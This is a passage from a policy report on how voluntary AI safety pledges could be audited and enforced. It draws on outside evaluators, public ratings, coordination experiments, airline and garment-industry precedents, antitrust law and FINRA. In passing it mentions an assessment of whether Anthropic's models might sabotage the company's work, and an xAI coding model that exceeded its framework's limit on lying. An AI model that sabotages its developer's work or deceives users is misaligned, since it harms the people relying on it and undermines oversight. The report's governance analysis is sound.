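Homewood and colleagues explain how an outsider could review whether a company follows its safety framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. For each part of the review, they describe a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. The table compares the minimalist and comprehensive approaches with the accord.

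| Question | Minimalist review | Comprehensive review | White House accord with its December dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A large accounting firm | A large accounting firm with subject experts | An external auditor or evaluator |
| What can they see? | Documents on how the company governs itself | Also internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems | Not specified |
| What is the standard? | The framework as written | A detailed list of controls based on the framework | Each company's own standards for its controls |
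| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | A summary of the findings | Nothing required |
| What follows a failure? | No delay to any release | Some actions wait until the company complies in key areas | The board committee ensures a fix; no delay required |
| When? | At no fixed time | Every 12 months | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date to finish |

A company could choose an audit close to the minimalist version while a competitor paid for the comprehensive one. Both could truthfully say that they had an external auditor, and the first could claim that it had kept the accord.

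No single type of firm has all the skills a compliance review needs. Large accounting firms know how to audit and keep secrets, but know little about the most advanced AI. Organisations such as METR know the models well, but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. Law firms are good at interviewing staff, and legal privilege could protect what they find. That might make the company more open with its reviewers, but it might also keep the findings from the public. A joint team would fill some of these gaps. Desai describes a recent step in this direction, in which the American accountants' institute and the AI certifier AIUC combined an audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

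Vague promises are a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's 2025 policy said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, so a reviewer could not find it in breach for choosing not to. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such terms with conditions that trigger a definite action. Until companies do so, a compliance review is hardest on those that have promised something specific. xAI and Nvidia, whose frameworks are the weakest among the accord's signatories, might therefore pass a review more easily than a rival with a stricter framework, and a compliance review alone could make a laggard look as good as the leaders.

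A review can put pressure on a company even if it carries no formal penalty. If it shows that the company knew about a danger and did nothing, a court may later treat that as evidence of negligence. This gives managers a reason to act on bad findings, but also a reason to keep the auditor away from areas likely to produce them.

By May 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission compliance reviews, and OpenAI had promised outside audits of its security controls. Published results are harder to find. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had broken some of its own rules, for example by finishing one set of tests three days late, but those findings came from its own review. A year later METR published its assessment of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR had seen unpublished material and largely agreed with the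 report's conclusion, but it assessed only Anthropic's argument about that risk and did not check whether the company had followed its whole framework.

### Who lets the evaluators in

Outside evaluators already test some models before release, but usually on terms the company sets. METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 went further than most. OpenAI let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

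METR doesn't charge companies for such evaluations, so it avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted the Gujarat audits. But it needs the companies' permission to see unreleased models, and a company that dislikes one report can refuse access to the next model. The risk of losing access can influence an evaluator much as a fee can. A rule that gave every approved evaluator access to every signatory's models would remove this pressure, as random assignment did in Gujarat.

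The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 should see far more than visiting testers do. If they can watch staff make decisions, a company will find it harder to prepare for an inspection. But both companies volunteered, and if a laggard refuses to admit evaluators, they can criticise only that refusal.

### Do bad grades make companies improve?

Outsiders can publish scores without a company's permission, and in other industries public scores have sometimes changed the worst performers most. In the 1990s Indonesia's government began publishing colour grades for factories' water pollution, from gold down to black. Jorge García, Thomas Sterner and Shakeb Afsah found in 2007 that pollution fell, especially at factories with poor records. Nicholas Powers and colleagues found in 2011 that public ratings of India's largest pulp and paper plants led dirty plants,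 but not cleaner ones, to cut pollution.

In a 2010 study of several hundred American companies, Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel found that those with poor environmental ratings later improved more than others. The effect came mainly from companies in heavily regulated industries and companies that could improve cheaply. A bad rating seems to work best when it has further consequences for the company or when the problem is easy to fix.

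Ratings can also easily get credit for improvements they didn't cause. A well-known 2003 study concluded that hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, and its end explained much of the fall in admissions.

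The evidence from AI companies has the same weakness. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework and promised a finished version within three months. It missed the deadline, and the Midas Project drew attention to the delay. In July researchers at rival companies criticised xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without a safety report, and in August xAI published both a framework and a report on Grok 4. The criticism may have prompted xAI to publish, but so may the European Union's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter xAI had just signed, and the law behind the code, which began to apply to such models that August.

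Whatever led xAI to publish its framework, doing so did not lastingly change its conduct. Within days, xAI released the coding model that exceeded the framework's limit on lying, and the company's rank in the Future of Life Institute's index later fell.

Meta moved the other way, from last place with an F in the Institute's first index in December 2024 to fourth in July 2026. It published its framework two months after the F, but the Seoul deadline fell in the same month, so the grade may not have prompted it. The index has also changed its companies and questions since then, which makes the two ranks hard to compare. The evidence from Mistral and Z.ai is clearer. Several public trackers had named them, but exposure alone had not led either company to publish a framework by mid-2026.

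### Why the worst company may not care

A low rank hurts a company only if people it depends on take notice. Anthropic sells to businesses and recruits staff partly on its reputation for safety, so losing first place would hurt it. A company that competes on price, or whose users want fewer restrictions, may lose few customers over an F, and its grade can't fall any further. The companies most sensitive to rankings are therefore probably near the top already.

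A company can also improve its score without becoming safer. Publishing a policy is easier than delaying a model, and a grader who relies on documents may reward both. Or the company can stop cooperating, as xAI did when it left the Institute's latest survey unanswered. Graders could discourage companies from staying silent by treating every unanswered question as a failure, but this would also penalise companies that keep good security measures secret.

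Exposing a laggard can even lead other companies to lower their standards. In the minimum-effort experiments, knowing the group's lowest effort didn't stop effort from collapsing in large groups. If an audit proved that one AI company had released a dangerous model without safeguards, a rival with a conditional clause in its pledge would have the confirmation it needed to relax its own safeguards. An audit showing that companies had kept their pledges would help more, since it could reassure a company that wrongly suspected its rivals. Homewood and colleagues similarly note that reviews are particularly valuable when companies define acceptable risk by what their competitors release.

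Bad audit results are most useful to those who can act on them. A corporate customer could refuse to buy from a company that failed its audit, and a government could exclude it from contracts. To do this, they need results they can compare, which six private reports with different scopes would not provide.

### Raising the bottom or certifying the minimum

The signatories could solve this by agreeing on one audit standard. The laggard would have to improve if the standard required more than the laggard does now and failing had serious consequences. But by Underdal's law, a standard that all six companies must accept would probably require little more than the least willing company already does. The laggard would then get the same certificate as the others, much as a dirty chemical plant could pass an audit of its management system.

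A common certificate also changes the incentives of careful companies. If customers see only that everyone passed, a company gets no credit for doing more and may cut back to the pass mark. How much that matters depends on the kind of risk. Take the four companies from the earlier example, with efforts of 2, 6, 8 and 10, and suppose that an audit with a pass mark of 4 brings all of them to exactly 4:

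| Kind of risk | Protection before the audit | Protection if everyone moves to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 2 | 4 |
| Weaker link, with the same weights as before | 8.25 | 7.5 |
| Sum of efforts | 26 | 16 |

The audit doubles protection against a pure weakest-link risk, such as an attacker looking for any model that will help. For a weaker-link risk such as loss of control, it leaves the public slightly worse off, and would help only if the pass mark were above 4.4. The example assumes that the careful companies drop to the pass mark, though they may have other reasons to stay above it.

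Graded results would reduce this problem. An auditor could rate each control separately on a common scale, like the one nuclear industry inspectors use for plants, and publish the ratings that wouldn't help an attacker. Careful companies would still get credit for exceeding the minimum, and customers could see which company was last. Grades would also weaken the temptation to misreport, which produced so many readings just under the limit in Gujarat, because a small exaggeration would no longer turn a failure into a pass.

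## Can companies keep out or punish a laggard?

When an audit or a public score exposes a laggard, someone still has to act on it. The other companies could refuse to admit a company that falls below a standard, expel a member that slips below it, or make it pay a penalty. These threats work only if the loss matters to the laggard, and the law limits what competitors may do to one another.

### Starting with a few members

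In the minimum-effort game, where everyone's earnings depend on the lowest effort in the group, large groups of students fell to the lowest effort level, while fixed pairs usually reached the highest. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, tested whether a large group could maintain a pair's high effort if it started as a pair and grew.

Each session had 12 students. Everyone earned $0.90 a round if all chose the highest effort, 7, and $0.30 if all chose 1. Some groups had all 12 players from the start. In the others, only two students played for the first five or six rounds, and the rest then joined, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In most of the growing groups, the newcomers had seen the lowest effort anyone chose in each earlier round. In three, they waited in another room and did not know the earlier results.

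| How the group formed | Groups | Lowest effort once all 12 were playing |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 from the start | 5 | Fell to 1 in all five |
| Grew from a pair, newcomers knew the history | 9 | At first 7 in three groups, 3 to 5 in three, 1 in three |
| Grew from a pair, newcomers did not know it | 3 | 1 in all three |

Slow growth therefore helped, though not reliably, and only when newcomers knew what the group had achieved. A newcomer who has seen a run of 7s expects another 7, and the existing players know this. When newcomers didn't know the group's history, at least six of the ten in every group chose less than 7 on their first turn.

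The pace of growth mattered too. In a follow-up experiment, Weber let four students act as managers and decide when to add players. All four added them too quickly, and effort fell. Two of them started over, added players more slowly, and ended with groups of 12 whose lowest efforts were 6 and 7.

AI pledges have started large or grown quickly. The Seoul commitments began with 16 organisations on one day, and the White House commitments went from seven companies to 15 in two months. A pledge on Weber's pattern would instead start with two or three companies, build a record that outsiders had verified, and show it to each new member. That record would have to be good, but a company that joined today would learn that four of the leading signatories had weakened their promises to pause.

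The laboratory also differs greatly from the AI industry. Students waiting to join collected a fixed payment and couldn't hurt the group, whereas an AI company waiting to join a pledge continues to release models.

### Choosing whom to deal with

*Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) reports an experiment in which some players could exclude one another. Students at Maastricht University played 30 rounds in groups of 8 or 24. In some groups, everyone had to play with everyone else. In the others, each player chose an effort level and which members to interact with, and two players interacted only if both agreed. All players could see what the others had done in every earlier round.

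A player who chose partners earned, in points,

(share of the other members who are partners) × (60 + 20 × lowest effort among the player and partners − 10 × own effort)

Suppose seven players in a group of eight choose 7 and the eighth chooses 1. A careful player who deals with everybody earns 10 points. A careful player who drops the careless one loses one of seven possible partners but earns 6/7 of 130 points, or about 111. If all seven do this, the careless player earns nothing.

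The averages over all 30 rounds were as follows:

| | Average effort | Average lowest effort |
|---|---|---|
| 8 players, no choice of partners | 4.00 | 2.93 |
| 8 players, choice of partners | 6.85 | 6.27 |
| 24 players, no choice of partners | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| 24 players, choice of partners | 6.83 | 5.41 |

The groups of eight started at similar levels, so the difference came from how players responded to one another. Players dropped a partner who had worked at least as hard as they had in only 0.6% of cases. They dropped a partner 38.5% of the time when that partner had made less effort than they had and the least of anyone they dealt with. More than 70% of the low-effort players who were dropped then raised their effort, and most asked to be taken back. After about ten rounds exclusion had almost disappeared, because hardly anyone gave the others a reason to exclude them.

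In just over half of the cases, excluding someone lowered the excluder's own earnings in the short run. Exclusion also didn't reform everyone. One student in a group of 24 kept returning to low effort until some of the others refused to deal with that student again.

The published version, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), reports that choosing partners helps players coordinate even when exclusion doesn't materially affect the excluded player. Being shunned may be enough to change some people's behaviour. In other experiments, however, people who chose a group to join rather than individual partners still failed to coordinate when one low effort could spoil the result for all.

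### When an excluded company can still cause the harm

Excluding a careless player in the Maastricht experiment cost that player money and also removed their choice from the minimum on which the others' earnings depended. On Hirshleifer's island, this would be like the careful owners building an inner wall and letting the careless neighbour's land flood.

Expelling a company from a joint safety pledge often does not protect against the misuse of AI models, because the company's model stays on sale and attackers can still use it.

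In the example with eight players, suppose the careless player's effort of 1 still counted after the others excluded that player. Each careful player would then earn 6/7 of 10 points, or about 8.6, instead of 10. Exclusion would only reduce the careful players' earnings unless the pressure persuaded the careless one to improve.

How much pressure AI companies can put on a laggard depends on what it needs from them. It may need little from a joint pledge beyond being able to say that it has signed. Some AI companies depend on Amazon, Google or Microsoft for computing power and on Nvidia for chips, and losing these would hurt them much more than being removed from the pledge. But a company with its own data centres could carry on for some time, and a joint refusal to supply a competitor is the kind of penalty most likely to break the law.

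Companies that punish a laggard should still share information about attacks with it. If the Frontier Model Forum's members found a way around their own models' safeguards and kept it from a laggard, the laggard's models would be easier to misuse, and the public would bear much of the harm. A group could refuse to certify a company and still warn it about attacks.

Expelling a company also ends any influence the group had over it, because the pledge no longer binds the company and reviewers lose their right to visit. The threat of expulsion may be more useful than expulsion itself. In Lenox and Nash's comparison of four trade associations, more polluting companies were more likely than cleaner ones to join only where the association couldn't credibly threaten to expel them. A similar threat could stop AI companies from signing just to look responsible, which would make a signature more informative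 even if the most dangerous company stayed outside.

### Raising the reward for care

If companies can't get rid of a laggard, they or their customers might be able to make care pay better. Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, looked for ways to rescue groups that had already sunk to a low effort. Students in Barcelona and Cleveland played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and earned, in experimental pesetas,

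200 − 5 × (own effort) + bonus × (lowest effort in the group)

For the first ten rounds the bonus was 6, which made effort barely worth the risk. The lowest effort in a group was zero in 71% of cases. The experimenters then raised the bonus for most groups to 8, 10 or 14 and told everyone. A player at zero could expect to earn more by raising their effort only if the other three were likely enough to raise theirs too. The table shows how sure the player had to be about each of them, assuming that they decided independently.

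| Bonus | Gain from moving up 10 hours if all do | Loss if any of the others stays at zero | Confidence needed in each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 50 | 94% |
| 8 | 30 | 50 | 85% |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 79% |
| 14 | 90 | 50 | 71% |

(The 2004 working paper prints 76% for the highest bonus, but its own payoffs give 71%.)

A higher bonus improved coordination, but a large increase worked no better than a small one. Brandts and Cooper think the increase worked mainly as a signal. Each player knew that the others had also just received a reason to try harder, so they could all increase their effort at the same time. Stopping the game and restarting it with the old bonus did not improve coordination. Raising the bonus ten rounds later still helped, but less.

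The improvement also lasted after the experimenters cut the bonus. This is more hopeful than the earlier result from van Huyck and colleagues, where effort collapsed again as soon as it cost money. Those groups had 14 to 16 members, who normally saw only the lowest effort. Brandts and Cooper's groups had four members, who saw all four efforts after each round, without names. In a companion experiment, groups recovered much less often if they saw only the lowest effort.

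A temporary reward might therefore have a lasting effect on a handful of AI companies that can see how careful each of them is. For example, large customers could announce that for two years they would favour suppliers whose safeguards had passed an audit. But everybody in the experiment did best when all worked hard. If a laggard gains customers by being less careful than its rivals, it has no reason to stay careful once the reward stops.

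### Airlines that had to pass an audit

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the trade body for most of the world's large airlines, has used an entry rule to enforce safety standards. In 2003 it launched a safety audit that checks an airline against more than 900 standards and recommended practices, from pilot training to maintenance. Airlines that pass go on a public register and must normally pass again every two years to stay on it. IATA then made registration a condition of membership and gave existing members a deadline. All its members have been on the register since April 2009.

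The exact number of airlines the rule removed is unclear. IATA said it represented some 265 airlines in 2005 and some 230 in 2009, but mergers and bankruptcies account for part of that fall. Its members' share of international traffic fell only from 94% to 93%, so the airlines that left must mostly have been small. IATA also offered weaker airlines training to help them pass.

Members and other registered airlines have fewer accidents per flight. IATA reported 0.92 accidents per million flights in 2024 for airlines on the register and 1.70 for the rest. In 2022 the gap was wider, at 0.70 against 2.82. These figures don't show how much of the difference the audit caused. Registered airlines tend to be larger, fly newer aircraft and come from countries with stricter regulators, so they would probably have had fewer accidents even without the audit.

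An airline has commercial reasons to stay on the register. Airlines sell seats on one another's flights, and a careful airline doesn't want its passengers flying with a dangerous partner. In 2004 the American regulator agreed to let US airlines use the IATA audit when checking the safety of foreign partners. An airline that fails the audit can therefore lose passengers as well as its membership.

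Expulsion doesn't stop an airline from flying, though, because only governments can ground it. This limit matters less in aviation than in AI. A crash mostly kills people on the careless airline's own plane, and worried passengers can choose another airline, but people can't protect themselves from an attack planned with an AI model by choosing a different company's model.

### Clothing brands that unions could take to arbitration

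On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories.

This was a binding contract, unlike the AI pledges. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. The brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. A union that thought a brand had broken its promises could complain to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives. Either side could then take the dispute to arbitration, and a court could enforce the result.

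In 2016, two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used this power to bring two cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague against two brands, whose names remained confidential. The unions accused the brands of failing to make suppliers fix their factories on time and of failing to help pay for the work. In September 2017 the arbitrators ruled that they could hear the cases, and both brands settled within about four months. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers.

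Unions brought only two cases in five years, though more than 200 brands had signed the Accord. The threat of arbitration may have made the other brands comply, or the unions may not have had the money for more cases. By the time the first Accord ended in 2018, the factories had fixed more than four-fifths of the hazards found in the original inspections. But a rival scheme set up by Walmart, Gap and other North American companies, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, gave unions no right to arbitration and reported fixing 93% of the hazards at its factories by the end of 2018. Both schemes could cut off a factory that refused repairs, so that threat may have mattered more than arbitration.

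An AI pledge could also let an outsider bring the case. Unlike a rival brand, a union has a reason to complain, and nobody would suspect it of trying to eliminate a competitor. A safety organisation or a body representing AI companies' employees could take this role. But the promises would have to be much more specific. Arbitrators can decide whether a factory installed fire doors by a certain date, but they would struggle to decide whether a company had kept a promise to use outside evaluators "as appropriate".

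The cases also took more than a year to settle, which is slow by the standards of AI releases, and $2.3 million would mean little to a leading AI company. Companies that dislike binding terms can set up a softer scheme of their own, as Walmart and Gap did.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets rules for its members and can discipline them. It might eventually decide who meets a common standard. It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modelled on the body that regulates American stockbrokers.

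In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight.

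Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted the government involved. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected, according to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it went any further.

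The planned functions are

- supporting tests of models by outsiders before release;
- setting rules for how companies report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

These measures would fill several gaps in the existing pledges. For instance, a shared interpretation of the Seoul promises would make it harder for each company to read them in its own favour. Certification would help settle who is fit to audit a company under the White House accord.

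The plan is much less clear about what happens to a company that falls short. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers. The working group also has not decided how membership would work, or whether the Authority should test models itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body. Some members think the Center has too few resources.

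Wallstreetcn reports that Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anybody can download, are not expected to be in the first round of assessments. They might come under the standards later if their models reached a capability threshold that the Authority would set. This is a serious gap for a weakest-link risk. The three founders already have the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, so their membership would do little to raise the minimum.

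Some of the companies that might have to meet the standards distrust the founders. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and argued that the dispute is about who writes the rules. Cohere has a commercial interest in the outcome, and its safety framework lacked five of the nine elements that METR looked for, so a strict entry test might exclude it. But the founders could also write a test that smaller rivals can't afford to pass. Neutral rule-makers and a right of appeal would help address both concerns.

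The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The working group had discussed possible leaders, including former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and had discussed METR's founder Beth Barnes as a possible scientific adviser, but it had not yet approached everyone on its list. No launch had been reported by early December. The six signatories of the White House accord must hire auditors by 31 December, so they will probably choose them before the Authority can certify any.

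### Deposits and minimum numbers of signatories

A pledge could carry a penalty without a permanent institution to impose it. Each company would pay a deposit into a fund when it signed and lose the money if an independent panel found that it had broken a specified promise.

For the deposit to deter a company that cares only about money, it must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of losing the deposit:

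D > G / p

If a company could earn an extra $500 million by skipping a safety test, and the panel had a 25% chance of catching it, the deposit would have to be more than $2 billion to deter it. If better checks raised that chance to 75%, about $670 million would be enough. Deposits therefore work best for promises that outsiders can easily verify, such as finishing a test before release. The forfeited money shouldn't go to the other signatories, because they would then profit from accusing a rival.

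The company with the most to gain from cheating also has the most reason not to pay a deposit. In 2009 the economists Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt proposed a way to reduce this problem. If any player doesn't pay, the others get their deposits back at once, so nobody risks money in a scheme that others have refused to join. If all the players pay, each gets its deposit back only after contributing. A player that prefers cooperation by everyone to cooperation by no one therefore has good reason to pay.

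An AI pledge could bind nobody until every company with a sufficiently capable model had signed. Treaties, similarly, often take effect only when enough countries have ratified them. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer needed at least 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals.

Such a rule removes the main risk in the minimum-effort game. In van Huyck and colleagues' version, a player who chose 7 could end up with 10 cents, while choosing 1 guaranteed 70. Suppose six players can each promise to choose 7 if all six sign, and to choose 1 otherwise. A player who signs earns $1.30 if everybody signs and 70 cents if anyone refuses, so signing can't leave the player worse off, provided everyone keeps their promises.

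If a pledge takes effect only when every company signs, each company has a veto. When the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the treaty couldn't take effect without Russia, and Russia won European support for joining the World Trade Organization at around the time it agreed to ratify. An AI laggard could likewise refuse to sign unless the text is weakened, as Underdal's law predicts. If the pledge needs only five of six companies, no single company can block it, but the one that doesn't sign can still release a dangerous model.

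Requiring a minimum number of signatories also doesn't stop companies from cheating after the pledge takes effect. That requirement would have to come with a deposit or some other penalty, at least for promises that are expensive to keep.

### The American law on agreements between competitors

Most of these designs require competitors to agree on how to treat one another or what to release, and such agreements invite scrutiny under competition law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

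Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff usually has to show first that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for instance by giving buyers a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

An agreement to pause or slow development is the riskiest design. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily see it as a limit on output, one of the classic offences under the Act. A September 2026 lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (under the name SpaceXAI) of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

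Shutting out a laggard may count as a group boycott. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had refused its burner a seal of approval, that competitors had influenced the tests, and that gas companies would not supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it held that expelling a member from a buying cooperative was not automatically illegal and that the rule of reason applied unless the group had market power or controlled something competitors needed. An AI association that only withheld a certificate would therefore face less legal risk than one whose members also withheld chips or computing power.

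The companies' most obvious defence is that the public would be safer, but *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) makes it difficult to use. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competition on price would lead to cheap, badly designed buildings and bridges that endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because courts applying the rule of reason consider how an agreement affects competition, and the rule doesn't allow "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable".

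An AI company would face the same objection if it argued that companies must agree to race less because racing is dangerous. A better argument is that an agreement improves competition. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, so a common test could help them compare models and reward the safer ones. This argument works for shared tests, incident reporting and published certificates. It is much harder to make for a slowdown, which delays products that customers want.

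### Replies and proposed safe harbours

Some lawyers think companies exaggerate the problem. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption. One pointed to the long history of industries using safety as a pretext for limiting competition. But many wanted official guidance. One of them, citing *Professional Engineers*, warned that if agencies began to weigh safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh other social goals too.

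Uncertainty can discourage companies even from lawful cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators to explain what coordination on safety they would permit. The main proposals for reducing the uncertainty are as follows:

| Proposal | What it would do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Guarantee the rule of reason for joint safety work and limit damages; allow temporary pauses tied to a specific danger | Congress must act; the present law excludes limits on output |
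| Copy the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Let companies share information about dangerous models | Would not cover a pause or an expulsion |
| Issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors | Set out which safety work the agencies regard as acceptable | Would not bind private plaintiffs |
| Ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter | State whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan | Applies to one plan; would not stop private lawsuits |

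In December 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission, voted against withdrawing them, and Felstead saw his vote as a sign that the agency might write new ones.

Officials have since been less encouraging. Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that seek both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration called this "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also propose a way to structure safety talks.

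The government's role in the White House accord doesn't exempt the signatories from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' approval of an agreement does not make it lawful unless a statute lets them authorize it. The signatories can meet to discuss standards, as the accord calls for, but they would have to defend any resulting agreement just as other competitors would.

### The position in Europe

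European Union law gives companies a clearer route to an exemption, but agreements to slow development are just as suspect under it. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". An agreement can still be lawful if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and preserves real competition.

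A 2023 regulation exempts many joint research projects, on the grounds that partners with complementary skills can produce better products sooner. It would suit companies that want to develop safety tests together. But it generally applies to competitors only if their combined market share is 25% or less, which the leading AI companies could exceed. It also doesn't cover agreements whose purpose is to limit output.

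The European Commission's 2023 guidelines also describe when companies can agree on sustainability standards with little risk of breaching competition law. The process must be open to all interested competitors, nobody may force outsiders to comply, and each participant must remain free to adopt a stricter standard. Whether AI safety counts as sustainability is untested, but an AI standard that met these conditions would avoid some of the worst dangers of a cartel.

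It is especially important that companies stay free to do more than the standard requires. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. All three had the technology to do better. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. AI companies could likewise turn a common safety standard into a maximum by agreeing, even informally, not to exceed it.

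In both jurisdictions, companies can reduce the risk by letting others decide whether to cut off a laggard. An independent body can publish the test and the results, and give any company that fails a right of appeal. Each customer or supplier can then decide alone whether to deal with that company. This is slower and less certain than a joint expulsion, and a laggard with loyal customers might lose very little.

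## What changes when government stands behind the pledge?

A private body can publish a signatory's poor results, but the signatory can ignore them if its customers stay. A government can apply rules to companies that never signed and impose penalties that signatories can't escape by withdrawing. A self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers relies on both powers, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modelled on it.

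### A private regulator with a statute behind it

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit company that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and punishes those who break the rules. It took its present form in 2007, is funded largely by its members' fees, and oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 individual brokers.

Most of FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's securities regulator, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties on appeal. A firm that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public, and no member may employ a broker FINRA has barred.

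FINRA imposed about $88 million in fines in 2023 and roughly $60 million in 2024. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million to customers, a record penalty at the time. FINRA expels firms much less often than it acts against individuals. In 2019, for example, it expelled six firms and barred 348 people.

A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that FINRA can't sue to collect its fines. Firms that want to stay in business pay anyway, because they can't trade with the public without FINRA's consent. An AI company that disliked a fine from a private body could leave that body and keep selling its models.

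| | FINRA | A purely private AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires it | A company can stay out |
| Rules | Take effect with the SEC's approval | Bind only companies that agree to them |
| Fines | A firm that won't pay can lose its business | A member can resign |
| Expulsion | Ends the firm's dealings with the public | The company keeps its customers |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | To whomever the members choose |
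| Inspectors and tests | Members pay | Members could pay |

Every row except the last requires a statute. The SEC's supervision also gives FINRA much more protection from antitrust claims than a private AI body would have.

Even with these powers, FINRA has not got rid of bad brokers. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7% had a history of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found work in the industry within a year, often at firms whose other advisers also had poor records. If a regulator tolerates such firms, the worst conduct can concentrate in a few of them while the industry's average looks acceptable.

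Critics also say that a body paid for by brokers is too gentle with them. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover the frauds of Allen Stanford and Bernard Madoff, both of whom ran member firms. Other critics think FINRA has too much power for a private company. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. An AI body with a similar power to close a company would need supervision from a government agency with enough expertise to disagree with it.

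### When promises to self-police are kept

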